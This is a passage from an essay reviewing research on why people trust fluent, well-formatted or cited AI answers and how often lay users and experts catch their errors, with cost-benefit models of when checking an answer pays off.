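Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, watched 16 people use two AI assistants for tasks in PowerPoint and Excel. One was a version of ChatGPT, and the other, SoftAIBot, used the same model but could also draw on the software's documentation. Fourteen participants assumed that SoftAIBot was correct because its response was well formatted. One said it was trustworthy because it gave "step-by-step sort of directions". Yet the researchers rated SoftAIBot's help as about 65% accurate, and nobody fully completed a task with either assistant.

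This small, early study suggests that layout affects trust but can't show how much. The researchers relied on what participants said and did, and didn't test the same instructions in different formats. SoftAIBot was also more accurate than ChatGPT, which scored 38% on the PowerPoint tasks and 45% on the Excel tasks, so people had some reason to trust it more. ChatGPT could also produce tidy numbered steps, and in one such list it told a participant to select a zigzag option that didn't exist in PowerPoint.

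Numbered steps should make some errors easier to notice, because a user who follows them will find that a menu option is missing. Ten of the 16 participants couldn't match wrong instructions to the software's menus. But many thought they were using the software badly or had a different version, rather than that the assistant had made the option up.

More recent research shows that presentation can affect trust. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), people rated posts that AI models had rewritten. They found posts rewritten by Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly more trustworthy than those rewritten by Gemma3:4b, a small Google model, and more complex instructions to the models led to higher ratings. Rewriting can change wording, length and layout together, so any of them could be responsible. To test layout alone, researchers would have to show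 people the same correct and incorrect instructions both as plain paragraphs and as numbered steps.

Readers have little reason to treat neat formatting as a sign of accuracy. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each model has its own formatting habits, which remain visible even after researchers replace every word with a placeholder. ChatGPT tended to use headings and put key points in bold, while Claude used simpler lists. A user who prefers one layout may therefore be responding to a model's usual style, which is the same whether its answer is right or wrong.

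### Citations that don't support the claim

A citation could be a better cue than tone or layout because it gives readers something to check. But early AI search engines often cited pages that didn't support their answers. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people examine answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat to 1,450 varied queries. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

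In one example, an answer said that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet (a planet outside the solar system). It cited a NASA page with the headline "NASA's Webb Confirms Its First Exoplanet". The source was real, reputable and on the right subject, but it didn't support the claim. Someone who read only the headline could easily think it did.

Liu and colleagues also found that answers people considered more useful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. A correlation this strong probably compares the averages of the four search engines, which would mean it rests on only four data points. The researchers suggest that engines that copied closely from web pages had more accurate citations but often included material that didn't answer the question. These figures come from systems from early 2023, so they don't measure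 how often current ones make the same mistakes.

### Do citations raise trust by being there?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, which linked either to relevant search results or to random ones taken from other people's questions. The researchers searched for even the relevant links after the model had written its answer, so these links were not the model's sources.

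Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. Participants could see a link's address by hovering over it, but they did this for only 9.8% of the answers with citations. When they checked random citations, they trusted those answers no more than answers without citations. Participants who checked also tended to give lower ratings, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

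Li and Aral also found that adding reference links to identical text raised trust, and that invalid or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. Only Ding and colleagues found a difference between good and bad links, possibly because their bad links led to visibly unrelated addresses, which may be easier to spot than broken links to plausible pages. In Li and Aral's experiment, the effect was statistically significant for questions about inflation policy, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for the other six topics, which included gun control, vaccines and climate change.

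*Search Arena* (2025) found that people voting on AI search answers preferred those with more citations, and that irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with their votes (0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. On SciArena, by contrast, users clearly preferred relevant citations that matched the claims, so people don't seem to favor irrelevant citations in every setting. People asking about scientific literature may be more likely to know the sources or to care whether they fit.

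### What happens when people open the sources

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, good sources made people more willing to accept correct answers and better at telling them from wrong ones. All of Theta's sources were real and relevant, and they mostly contained accurate information. For answers without explanations, adding sources raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%. If disagreement counts as flagging an answer, discrimination (d′) rose from about −0.33 to 0.15. It was negative without sources because people disagreed with correct answers more often than with wrong ones.

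The benefit was largest when people opened a source, but 189 of the 308 participants never did.

| Sources | Participants who answered correctly when Theta was right | Participants who answered correctly when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None offered | 73% | 20% |
| Offered, but not opened | 75% | 24% |
| At least one opened | 82% | 37% |

People chose whether to click on a source, so those who did may have been more careful or doubtful to begin with. When Theta was wrong, 63% of the final answers from people who had clicked were still wrong. They may have read only part of a page, or missed that it contradicted the answer. People who clicked spent about two minutes on a question, compared with about one minute for those who didn't.

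Kim and colleagues report that 29 participants said they had rejected answers because there were no links. This habit could be useful if a system adds citations only when it has found evidence for a claim, but it doesn't protect users from a system that attaches links to everything, including claims that the linked pages don't support.

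## What novices and domain experts catch

Someone who knows a subject can sometimes reject a wrong answer about it without opening a source, partly because they can compare the text with facts they already know. A biologist who reads that cells copy their DNA during meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm, knows that they copy it beforehand. Specialists also know what is usual. A dermatologist has seen many harmless moles with uneven borders, so an uneven border alone won't convince them that a mole is cancerous. Finally, specialists often know where errors tend to occur. A programmer, for example, may start by checking the condition that ends a loop.

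Experience with AI is different from expertise in a subject. People who use a chatbot every day may learn that it invents references but still not know whether tremor is a common symptom of Alzheimer's disease. A professor may know the subject thoroughly but not know what kinds of mistakes chatbots make. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten scholarly experts evaluated a model's answers to research questions. Only one to three of them mentioned any given type of hallucination unprompted. Given a list of error types to look for, five identified false citation details.

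### Errors in a reader's own field

Expertise reduces the Moses illusion but doesn't remove it. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) had graduate students in biology and history answer questions about both subjects while watching for errors. One question was "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?", where "oil" should have been "gold". Students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat those errors later, but they still missed some, even when the wrong words were bold and underlined.

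Each student was an expert in one subject and a novice in the other, so differences in intelligence or general diligence can't explain the result. The history students may still have tried harder on the history questions. Cantor and Marsh conclude that even experts sometimes use shortcuts to judge whether a statement is true instead of recalling the fact. Partial matching could explain the example, since oil and gold are both valuable and people rushed to extract both from the American West.

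### Programmers and ChatGPT's early answers

Programmers can test an answer rather than just read it, but they also miss errors. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. The answers came from GPT-3.5, so this rate is weak evidence about current systems.

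ChatGPT's errors were often hard to see, partly because 98% of its code examples had valid syntax. Its most common problem was misunderstanding a concept in the question. When one person asked why the file-upload area on a web page wasn't showing, ChatGPT explained how to set the file's path and find the file on the computer, while the human answer fixed the page.

Twelve programmers then compared 56 pairs of answers, each with one from ChatGPT and one from a human. They failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect ChatGPT answers. They had more help than most chatbot users, because they could see a human answer to the same question, search the web and run the code. All 12 tested at least part of an answer in their own programming software.

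When Kabir and colleagues asked participants why they had missed errors, seven mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and its thorough, easy-to-read solutions, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. However, the researchers found no significant relation between overlooking errors and knowing the topic. This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help, because every participant was a programmer and 56 pairs of answers were only enough to detect a large difference. Participants also had some ability to judge correctness, since on average they rated the human answers as more correct (4.41, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's).

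### Lay people and doctors

The largest recent comparison of lay people and specialists concerns skin disease. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI system's diagnosis, which was right for ten and wrong for two. Some participants saw only the diagnosis and the system's confidence. Others also read an explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images.

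| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Verdict and written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The explanation made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Lay people gained overall only because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects were the same at other accuracy levels, advice with an explanation would do more harm than good when the AI was right less than about 61% of the time.

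The explanations rarely described a skin feature that wasn't there, but they often relied on ambiguous ones. In one case, the AI had mistaken an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by saying "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay reader could see some asymmetry in the photograph and feel that they had checked the claim, but to judge the diagnosis they would also need to know how much asymmetry is normal in harmless moles.

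Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians and found that wrong AI advice barely changed their accuracy, whether or not it came with an explanation. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the lead researcher says clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while non-experts may use the same explanation to form their initial opinion.

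This account is plausible, but the contrast between the two groups is weak evidence for it because the doctors had a much harder task. They had to name the disease in a photograph without a list of options, and on their own they put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice could therefore have lowered their accuracy by at most about 11.5 points, roughly half the drop among lay people who read explanations.

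A fairer comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 13 points. But students who rejected a wrong suggestion and named another wrong disease also counted as deferential, so the gap may partly reflect how much dermatology people knew, not only how readily they followed the AI.

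Doctors may also be more likely to defer to the AI if they see its answer before forming their own. When the AI's answers came with written explanations, the share of doctors who deferred was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's answer first. But each group had only about 19 doctors, so the difference is about four people.

Comparable evidence about law is scarce. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), lay people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. The model's advice used more complex language, which participants may have mistaken for quality. But the experiment didn't test whether they could find errors, and no lawyers judged the same advice. Some lawyers have filed documents citing cases that ChatGPT invented, so lawyers can miss such errors, but these incidents don't show how often they do.

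### When doctors receive wrong advice

In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Both groups could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but the researchers had put errors into three of the six that one group received. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that scores for diagnostic reasoning averaged 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with the original advice and 76.1% in the other group.

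If the flawed advice affected only the three altered cases, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was still right in about 62% of those. But some physicians may never have read the advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice misleading the other. It also included only physicians who had taken the course, so it can't show whether the training helped. Wrong advice can also mislead doctors when it comes from people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy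 whether or not it was labelled as AI-generated.

A mammogram (breast X-ray) study by Dratsch and colleagues gives the clearest estimate of how much experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram looked after seeing a suggestion they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which made the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

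| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

In the d′ values, a hit is a correct rating after a wrong suggestion, and a false alarm is a wrong rating after a right suggestion. The values are probably too low, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category. The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so the very experienced radiologists didn't resist errors simply by distrusting every suggestion. The least experienced radiologists rejected right and wrong suggestions about equally often.

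Even so, the very experienced radiologists judged incorrectly more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were categories without any prose, so these errors didn't depend on well-written text, but they may have depended on the ten correct suggestions at the start.

Specialists are more likely to accept a wrong answer when they think the cited evidence supports it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions on their own, read an AI system's answers and citations, and then decided whether to change their answers. The system raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong.

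| Physician's view of the citations | Kept the correct answer | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None supported the AI's answer | 23 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. A physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, so judging the citations supportive could be a result of being persuaded as well as a cause. The physicians also used the system well in other cases, adopting the AI's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right.

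Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, were less inclined to change their minds. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts had an AI system's help in estimating the share of tumour cells in samples. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert's first estimate and the AI's advice fell on opposite sides of a 25% threshold, and the expert moved to the AI's side. These changes corrected 29 errors but created 38 new ones. The new errors are about 7% of all assessments. That total includes assessments in which the AI was right, so wrong advice must have misled the experts at a higher rate.

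A randomised trial in cardiology was more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses by AMIE, a medical AI system, and that oversight by cardiologists usually caught such errors. In one case, AMIE described a heart muscle abnormality that the scan results did not explicitly mention. A cardiologist could notice this by checking the response against the patient's records, which is easier than recalling an obscure fact. However, the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they missed.

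### Noticing an error and changing an answer

An expert can notice an AI system's error without changing their own answer, and this is often the right response. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos on their own. They then saw the system's ratings and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the system's ratings by at least two points, and they analysed 26 of these errors.

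The experts' agreement averaged 2.73 out of 5 for the planted errors and 3.85 for the system's correct ratings. A randomly chosen planted error received less agreement than a randomly chosen correct rating about 77% of the time (AUC = 0.77), compared with 50% by chance. The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They could tell the two apart fairly well (d′ ≈ 1.1) but were reluctant to object (c ≈ 0.7). They caught 29% of errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off.

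After giving their own ratings, the experts revised only 21% of them when shown a planted error and 17% when shown a correct rating. An expert who recognised a planted error had good reason to keep the original rating. Of the roughly 65 ratings they revised after planted errors, about 11 moved towards the error and away from the best answer. The low revision rate after correct ratings is more of a problem, because some of the experts' own ratings were wrong and the system could have helped correct them.

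*EduPanel* tested teaching judgement more than subject knowledge. Dong and colleagues did not plant errors that viewers could find only with knowledge from outside the video, and they had no lay comparison group. One video did contain an unplanted error of this kind, placing the copying of DNA in the first phase of meiosis when it happens earlier. The AI system caught the error, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

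### Does experience with AI help?

People who are skilled at using AI seem to challenge more of its failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, analysed about 21,000 conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 to 2025. They use "AI fluency" to mean skill in working with AI, not how well a text reads. They counted a failure as visible if the user reacted to it, for instance by correcting the chatbot, and as invisible if the conversation seemed to go well despite it. Among the most skilled users, 59% of conversations with failures contained only visible ones, compared with 12% among the least skilled.

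The most skilled users also had far more failures, partly because they attempted harder tasks. The paper's percentages imply these approximate numbers for every 100 conversations:

| Failures in the conversation | Most skilled users | Least skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Only visible | 38 | 3 |
| Both visible and invisible | 12 | Fewer than 1 |
| Only invisible | 14 | 21 |
| None | 36 | 76 |

Invisible failures therefore occurred in about 26 of every 100 conversations with the most skilled users and 21 of every 100 with the least skilled, even though the skilled users reacted to many more failures.

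The link between skill and visible failures is also partly circular. A language model labelled users as skilled partly because they questioned and refined the chatbot's answers, and other models labelled a failure visible when the user responded to it. Someone who objects to an answer would therefore tend to be rated more skilled and to have more visible failures. The link remained when Potts and Sudhof accounted for the length of the conversation and the difficulty of the task, but that doesn't remove the overlap between the labels. The researchers also didn't measure domain knowledge, so a lawyer who corrects a chatbot about the law may look skilled with AI because of their legal training.

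Using a chatbot often does little to help people catch errors in a subject they don't know. Huang and Hong (2025), in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, asked 15 young people with computing backgrounds to judge 30 ChatGPT answers about Alzheimer's disease, two of which were wrong. Fourteen of the participants used ChatGPT at least several times a week. From their own knowledge, only three rejected the claim that some patients have recovered from the disease, and none rejected the claim that tremor is a common symptom, though some said they were unsure. When they could also see Google search results, three rejected the tremor claim, but more people than before accepted the recovery claim. The study had only two wrong answers and no medical group for comparison, so it can only illustrate the point.

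Everyday use may also teach people mainly about errors that are easy to see. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 58% of those who had come across hallucinations said poor content quality was the main sign. A fluent, plausible error lacks that sign, so a user can become good at spotting bad answers without getting better at spotting this kind of error.

People who know more about AI may be worse at judging how well they perform with it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports on two studies led by Aalto University in Finland. In the first, 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points. Those with higher AI literacy tended to be more confident and less accurate about their performance. The second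 study, with 452 people, replicated these findings.

The researchers promised extra pay for accurate estimates, so the overconfidence probably wasn't just carelessness. Most participants sent ChatGPT no more than one prompt per problem and often accepted the answer without checking it. Someone who gets 13 answers right but believes they got 17 right must have taken at least four wrong answers to be correct, if that belief reflects their view of each answer. But the studies measured confidence in a total score, not the detection of particular errors. The link with AI literacy is also a correlation, and people who rate themselves highly on AI may be more confident in general.

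These results are consistent with Potts and Sudhof's if people can understand how a language model works and still accept its answers without questioning them. The physicians in Pakistan had spent part of a 20-hour course studying critical evaluation, but flawed advice still lowered their scores.

### How large is the experts' advantage?

Novices catch fewer errors in a field than its experts do, but the size of the gap is uncertain. After a wrong suggestion, the most experienced radiologists were right 26 percentage points more often than the least experienced. The gap between doctors and medical students was much smaller, and the programming study found none. The tasks and measures varied too widely for an average to mean much, and the studies of law provide no estimate.

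Motivation may explain part of the gap. Lay people in an online study lose nothing by misjudging a stranger's mole, while doctors may see the same exercise as a test of their competence. Only Cantor and Marsh compared the same people inside and outside their field, but couldn't ensure that they cared equally about both subjects. A stronger test would be to pay lay people and specialists for each correct judgement of the same AI-written answers.

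Giving novices and specialists equal time wouldn't make for an even comparison either, because a specialist needs less time to judge the same answer. A shortage of time also doesn't affect every kind of mistake equally. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't change how often wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement, but it made the resulting errors larger.

People who stand to gain the most from AI tend to be the least able to judge it. In Xu and colleagues' study, deferential lay participants were less accurate than the others before they saw any advice (65.8% versus 72.5%). *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists in blood diseases. Biased suggestions markedly reduced these gains. A hospital that gives such a tool to junior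 doctors because it helps them most is probably giving it to the doctors least likely to notice its mistakes.

The experts' advantage may also shrink as AI systems improve. A system that no longer makes basic mistakes will still make mistakes about rare conditions, unsettled science and unusual cases, where specialists are also less sure of the answer. Most of the studies used errors that researchers planted or older models made, so their results may overstate how many of a current system's errors an expert would catch.

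## Why readers seldom check a plausible answer

A reader who doesn't know enough to judge an answer can still look it up, but many don't. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most participants never opened any of the sources they were offered. Checking takes time, so skipping it can be sensible. A simple rule compares its cost with what it is likely to save. A reader should check when:

p × k × L > c

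Here p is the reader's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, k is the chance that checking would reveal the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the time and effort that checking takes.

Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that a ticket is refundable. A mistake would cost $100. Reading the company's terms would take a few minutes, worth $3, and would catch an existing error nine times out of ten. If the traveller thinks there is a 2% chance that the chatbot is wrong, checking saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × $100 = $1.80, which is less than the $3 of time it takes. At 10%, checking saves an average of $9 and is worthwhile, and the break-even point is 3.3%.

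Fluent text affects this decision mainly by lowering the reader's estimate of p. If the true chance of error is 10% but a clear, confident answer makes it seem like 2%, the traveller skips a check that would have been worth $6 on average after its cost. Skipping it is the right choice for someone who believes the risk is 2%, so the traveller isn't being careless. A garbled answer would have raised the estimate without any effort from the reader.

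People often start checking properly only after something looks wrong. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes an earlier study of 22 professional analysts who were verifying an AI system's analyses. They first looked at what the system had done, and when something seemed off, they checked whether the results made sense. A fluent, plausible error may never prompt that second check.

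Checking an answer is also harder for some people than for others. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that slow connections, expensive mobile data and paywalls make it harder to check answers in poorer regions. A reader who finds an error must also look for the correct answer. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) counts this search as part of the work of verification.

### When not checking is reasonable

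If the chatbot in the example is wrong only 2% of the time, the traveller does better by trusting it. Unchecked errors would cost an average of $2 per answer, while checking every answer would cost $3, plus 20 cents for the errors that checking misses. When nothing depends on the answer, even a high chance of error doesn't justify a check. A check also isn't worthwhile when it is unlikely to catch an error. If k is 0.2 and p is 10%, a check saves an average of $2 but costs $3.

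Checking everything would use up much of the time that a chatbot saves. One study found that 88% of messages in information-seeking conversations contained a claim worth checking. Readers have to choose which claims to check, and even if they choose well, they will miss some errors and never learn of them.

The rule leaves out one benefit of checking: each check gives the reader some evidence about how often the system is wrong. Someone who never checks because p seems low can't discover that their estimate is wrong. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models when people should inspect the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps. It argues that as agents improve, checks become less useful for catching errors and more useful for keeping users' trust accurate.

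### How thoroughly to check

Readers also decide how long to spend on a check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, models this choice and derives an error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. Several of its predictions follow if each extra minute of checking finds a constant share of the remaining errors. If q is the system's error rate, the rate after t minutes of checking is q × e^(−λt), where λ is the speed at which checking finds errors. A reader should stop when another minute would cost as much as it saves. If a minute costs w, that point is where:

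q × e^(−λt) = w / (λ × L)

The right-hand side doesn't contain q, so a well-informed reader checks a worse system for longer but stops at the same rate of remaining errors. The table assumes a minute of checking costs $1, an error costs $100 and λ is 0.3, so each minute finds about a quarter of the remaining errors. The overtrusting reader believes the error rate is a fifth of its true value.

| True error rate | Well-informed reader: time spent | Well-informed reader: errors left per 100 answers | Overtrusting reader: time spent | Overtrusting reader: errors left per 100 answers |
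|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0 min | 3.3 | 0.6 min | 16.7 |
| 10% | 3.7 min | 3.3 | none | 10 |
| 5% | 1.4 min | 3.3 | none | 5 |
| 2% | none | 2 | none | 2 |

When the system's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, the well-informed reader saves more than four minutes per answer but lets through as many errors as before. The reader rightly decides to check less in this case, which is different from the effect of rare errors on attention.

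Trusting too much is also more expensive than trusting too little. When 20% of answers are actually wrong, time and errors together cost the well-informed reader $9.31 per answer and the overtrusting reader $17.27. A reader who assumes that every answer is wrong would spend 11 minutes on each, at a cost of about $12. *Counting the Bandages* therefore advises people to "be wrong in the paranoid direction" if they must misjudge a model.

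Making answers easier to verify helps in a way that better accuracy alone does not. If checking found errors twice as fast, the well-informed reader would leave 1.7 errors uncaught per 100 answers instead of 3.3, and at a 10% error rate would also spend less time. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) argues that sources make answers easier to verify, while explanations may only make an answer feel complete.

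It isn't clear how closely people follow this model. *Counting the Bandages* tested two of the model's predictions on AI reviewers rather than people. The paper also cites an experiment with consultants, in which the researchers chose a task that looked ordinary but that the AI handled badly. Consultants who had the AI worked faster than those who didn't, and were wrong more often. The model predicts this for people who overtrust a system, but the experiment didn't vary how much the consultants trusted the AI.

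### Following wrong answers to reasoning problems

In some tasks, people can check an answer just by thinking about it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven problems from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the intuitive answer is wrong. In one well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five, because a 10-cent ball would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

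Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some problems and the intuitive wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the problems correctly. People with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one.

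Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. If overriding an answer counts as flagging it as wrong, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.6 and their criterion (c) about 1.1. They could partly tell wrong answers from correct ones but were very reluctant to override either.

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. Across all three experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. They overrode it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overrode it but answered incorrectly the other 7.1%.

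The 73.2% probably overstates how often people gave up thinking. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and participants without it got more than half of the problems wrong. Someone who thought "10 cents", asked the chatbot and saw the same answer would count as having surrendered, although the chatbot only confirmed their own mistake. The experiments recorded people's answers but did not measure how much thought went into them.

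Following the chatbot wasn't a bad strategy overall, because it was right about half the time, slightly more often than people working alone. With access to it, people averaged about 51% accuracy (the mean of 71.0% and 31.5%), around five points higher than without it. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. But confidence rose by more than accuracy did, from 65.3% to 77.0%, and didn't fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers.

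The other two experiments tested a time limit and a combination of payment and feedback. Limiting participants to 30 seconds per problem lowered accuracy, but there was no reliable evidence that it made them less selective about which answers they followed. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and overrode fewer of the correct ones (7.8% versus 12.4%). These rates imply a d′ of about 1.2, compared with 0.3 in the control group, so these participants were better at picking out errors and not simply more suspicious.

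Money had almost no effect on the Moses illusion in Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments, but payment combined with feedback did have an effect in Shaw and Nave's. One likely reason for the difference is that extra effort has a good chance of revealing the mistake in a reasoning problem. Another is that the feedback showed participants that the chatbot was sometimes wrong, which probably made them expect more errors. Shaw and Nave never tested payment without feedback, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

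### An answer in place of "I don't know"

People who can't check an answer can still decline to use it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI advice makes them less likely to decline. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all the questions wrong.

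| Experiment | Participants | "Don't know" or blank, without AI | "Don't know" or blank, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money at stake | 812 in total | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | (same experiment) | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money at stake | 843 in total | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | (same experiment) | 41% | 8% |
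| 4: AI answers always shown, no money at stake | 853 in total | 35% | 1% |
| 4: AI answers always shown, money at stake | (same experiment) | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people with AI advice got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% without it. Those with advice answered more questions but gave fewer correct answers, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as supplying answers to questions they would otherwise have left blank. Experiment 2 also measured confidence from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, it averaged 75.9 with AI advice and 29.6 without it.

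In the versions with money at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Answering therefore paid only if they had more than a 50% chance of being right. At the average rates in experiment 2, someone with AI advice would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions and someone without it about 8 cents, while someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

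The stakes made people more careful. In experiment 3, participants asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and the share of correct answers among people with access to AI rose from 11% to 16%. But this group still declined far fewer questions than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but the three experiments that tested this showed no significant weakening.

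These results show a strong effect of having an answer available, but they don't isolate the effect of fluent writing. The researchers suggest three explanations: people may trust the AI, having an answer available may make committing to one feel easier, or fluency may suppress the doubt that would normally make people pause. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that also offered the same wrong answers in clumsy language. Some participants may also have assumed the researchers wanted them to use a tool built into the survey.

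The questions were also unusual. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often answered most of them correctly, although all failed on the hardest one. Someone used to a chatbot being right most of the time has some reason to prefer its answer to "I don't know". The experiments didn't test whether people are as willing to replace "I don't know" with the chatbot's answer when its advice is usually correct. They also didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere.

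### Some people always check and others never do

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to log the pages that 199 participants opened while answering six multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, which included links to sources and was wrong half the time. A button next to the chatbot opened a Google search for the question, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot.

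Participants checked much more often than the people in Ding and colleagues' experiment, opening at least one page on roughly 60% of the questions. Eighty-two opened a page other than an AI tool for all six questions, 54 did so for some, and 63 for none. This rate is probably higher than in everyday use. Participants knew that the extension was recording them, the search button was always in view, and most people who started the survey left after reading in the introduction that they had to install the extension.

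The researchers detected no link between whether the chatbot was right and whether participants looked elsewhere. The errors were plausible enough not to prompt extra checks. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other sources, although the researchers measured trust after the task, which may have affected it. People were somewhat more likely to open non-AI pages when they thought a question was too difficult for the chatbot. So p in the rule seems to have depended mostly on what people thought of chatbots in general, and hardly at all on whether the particular answer was wrong.

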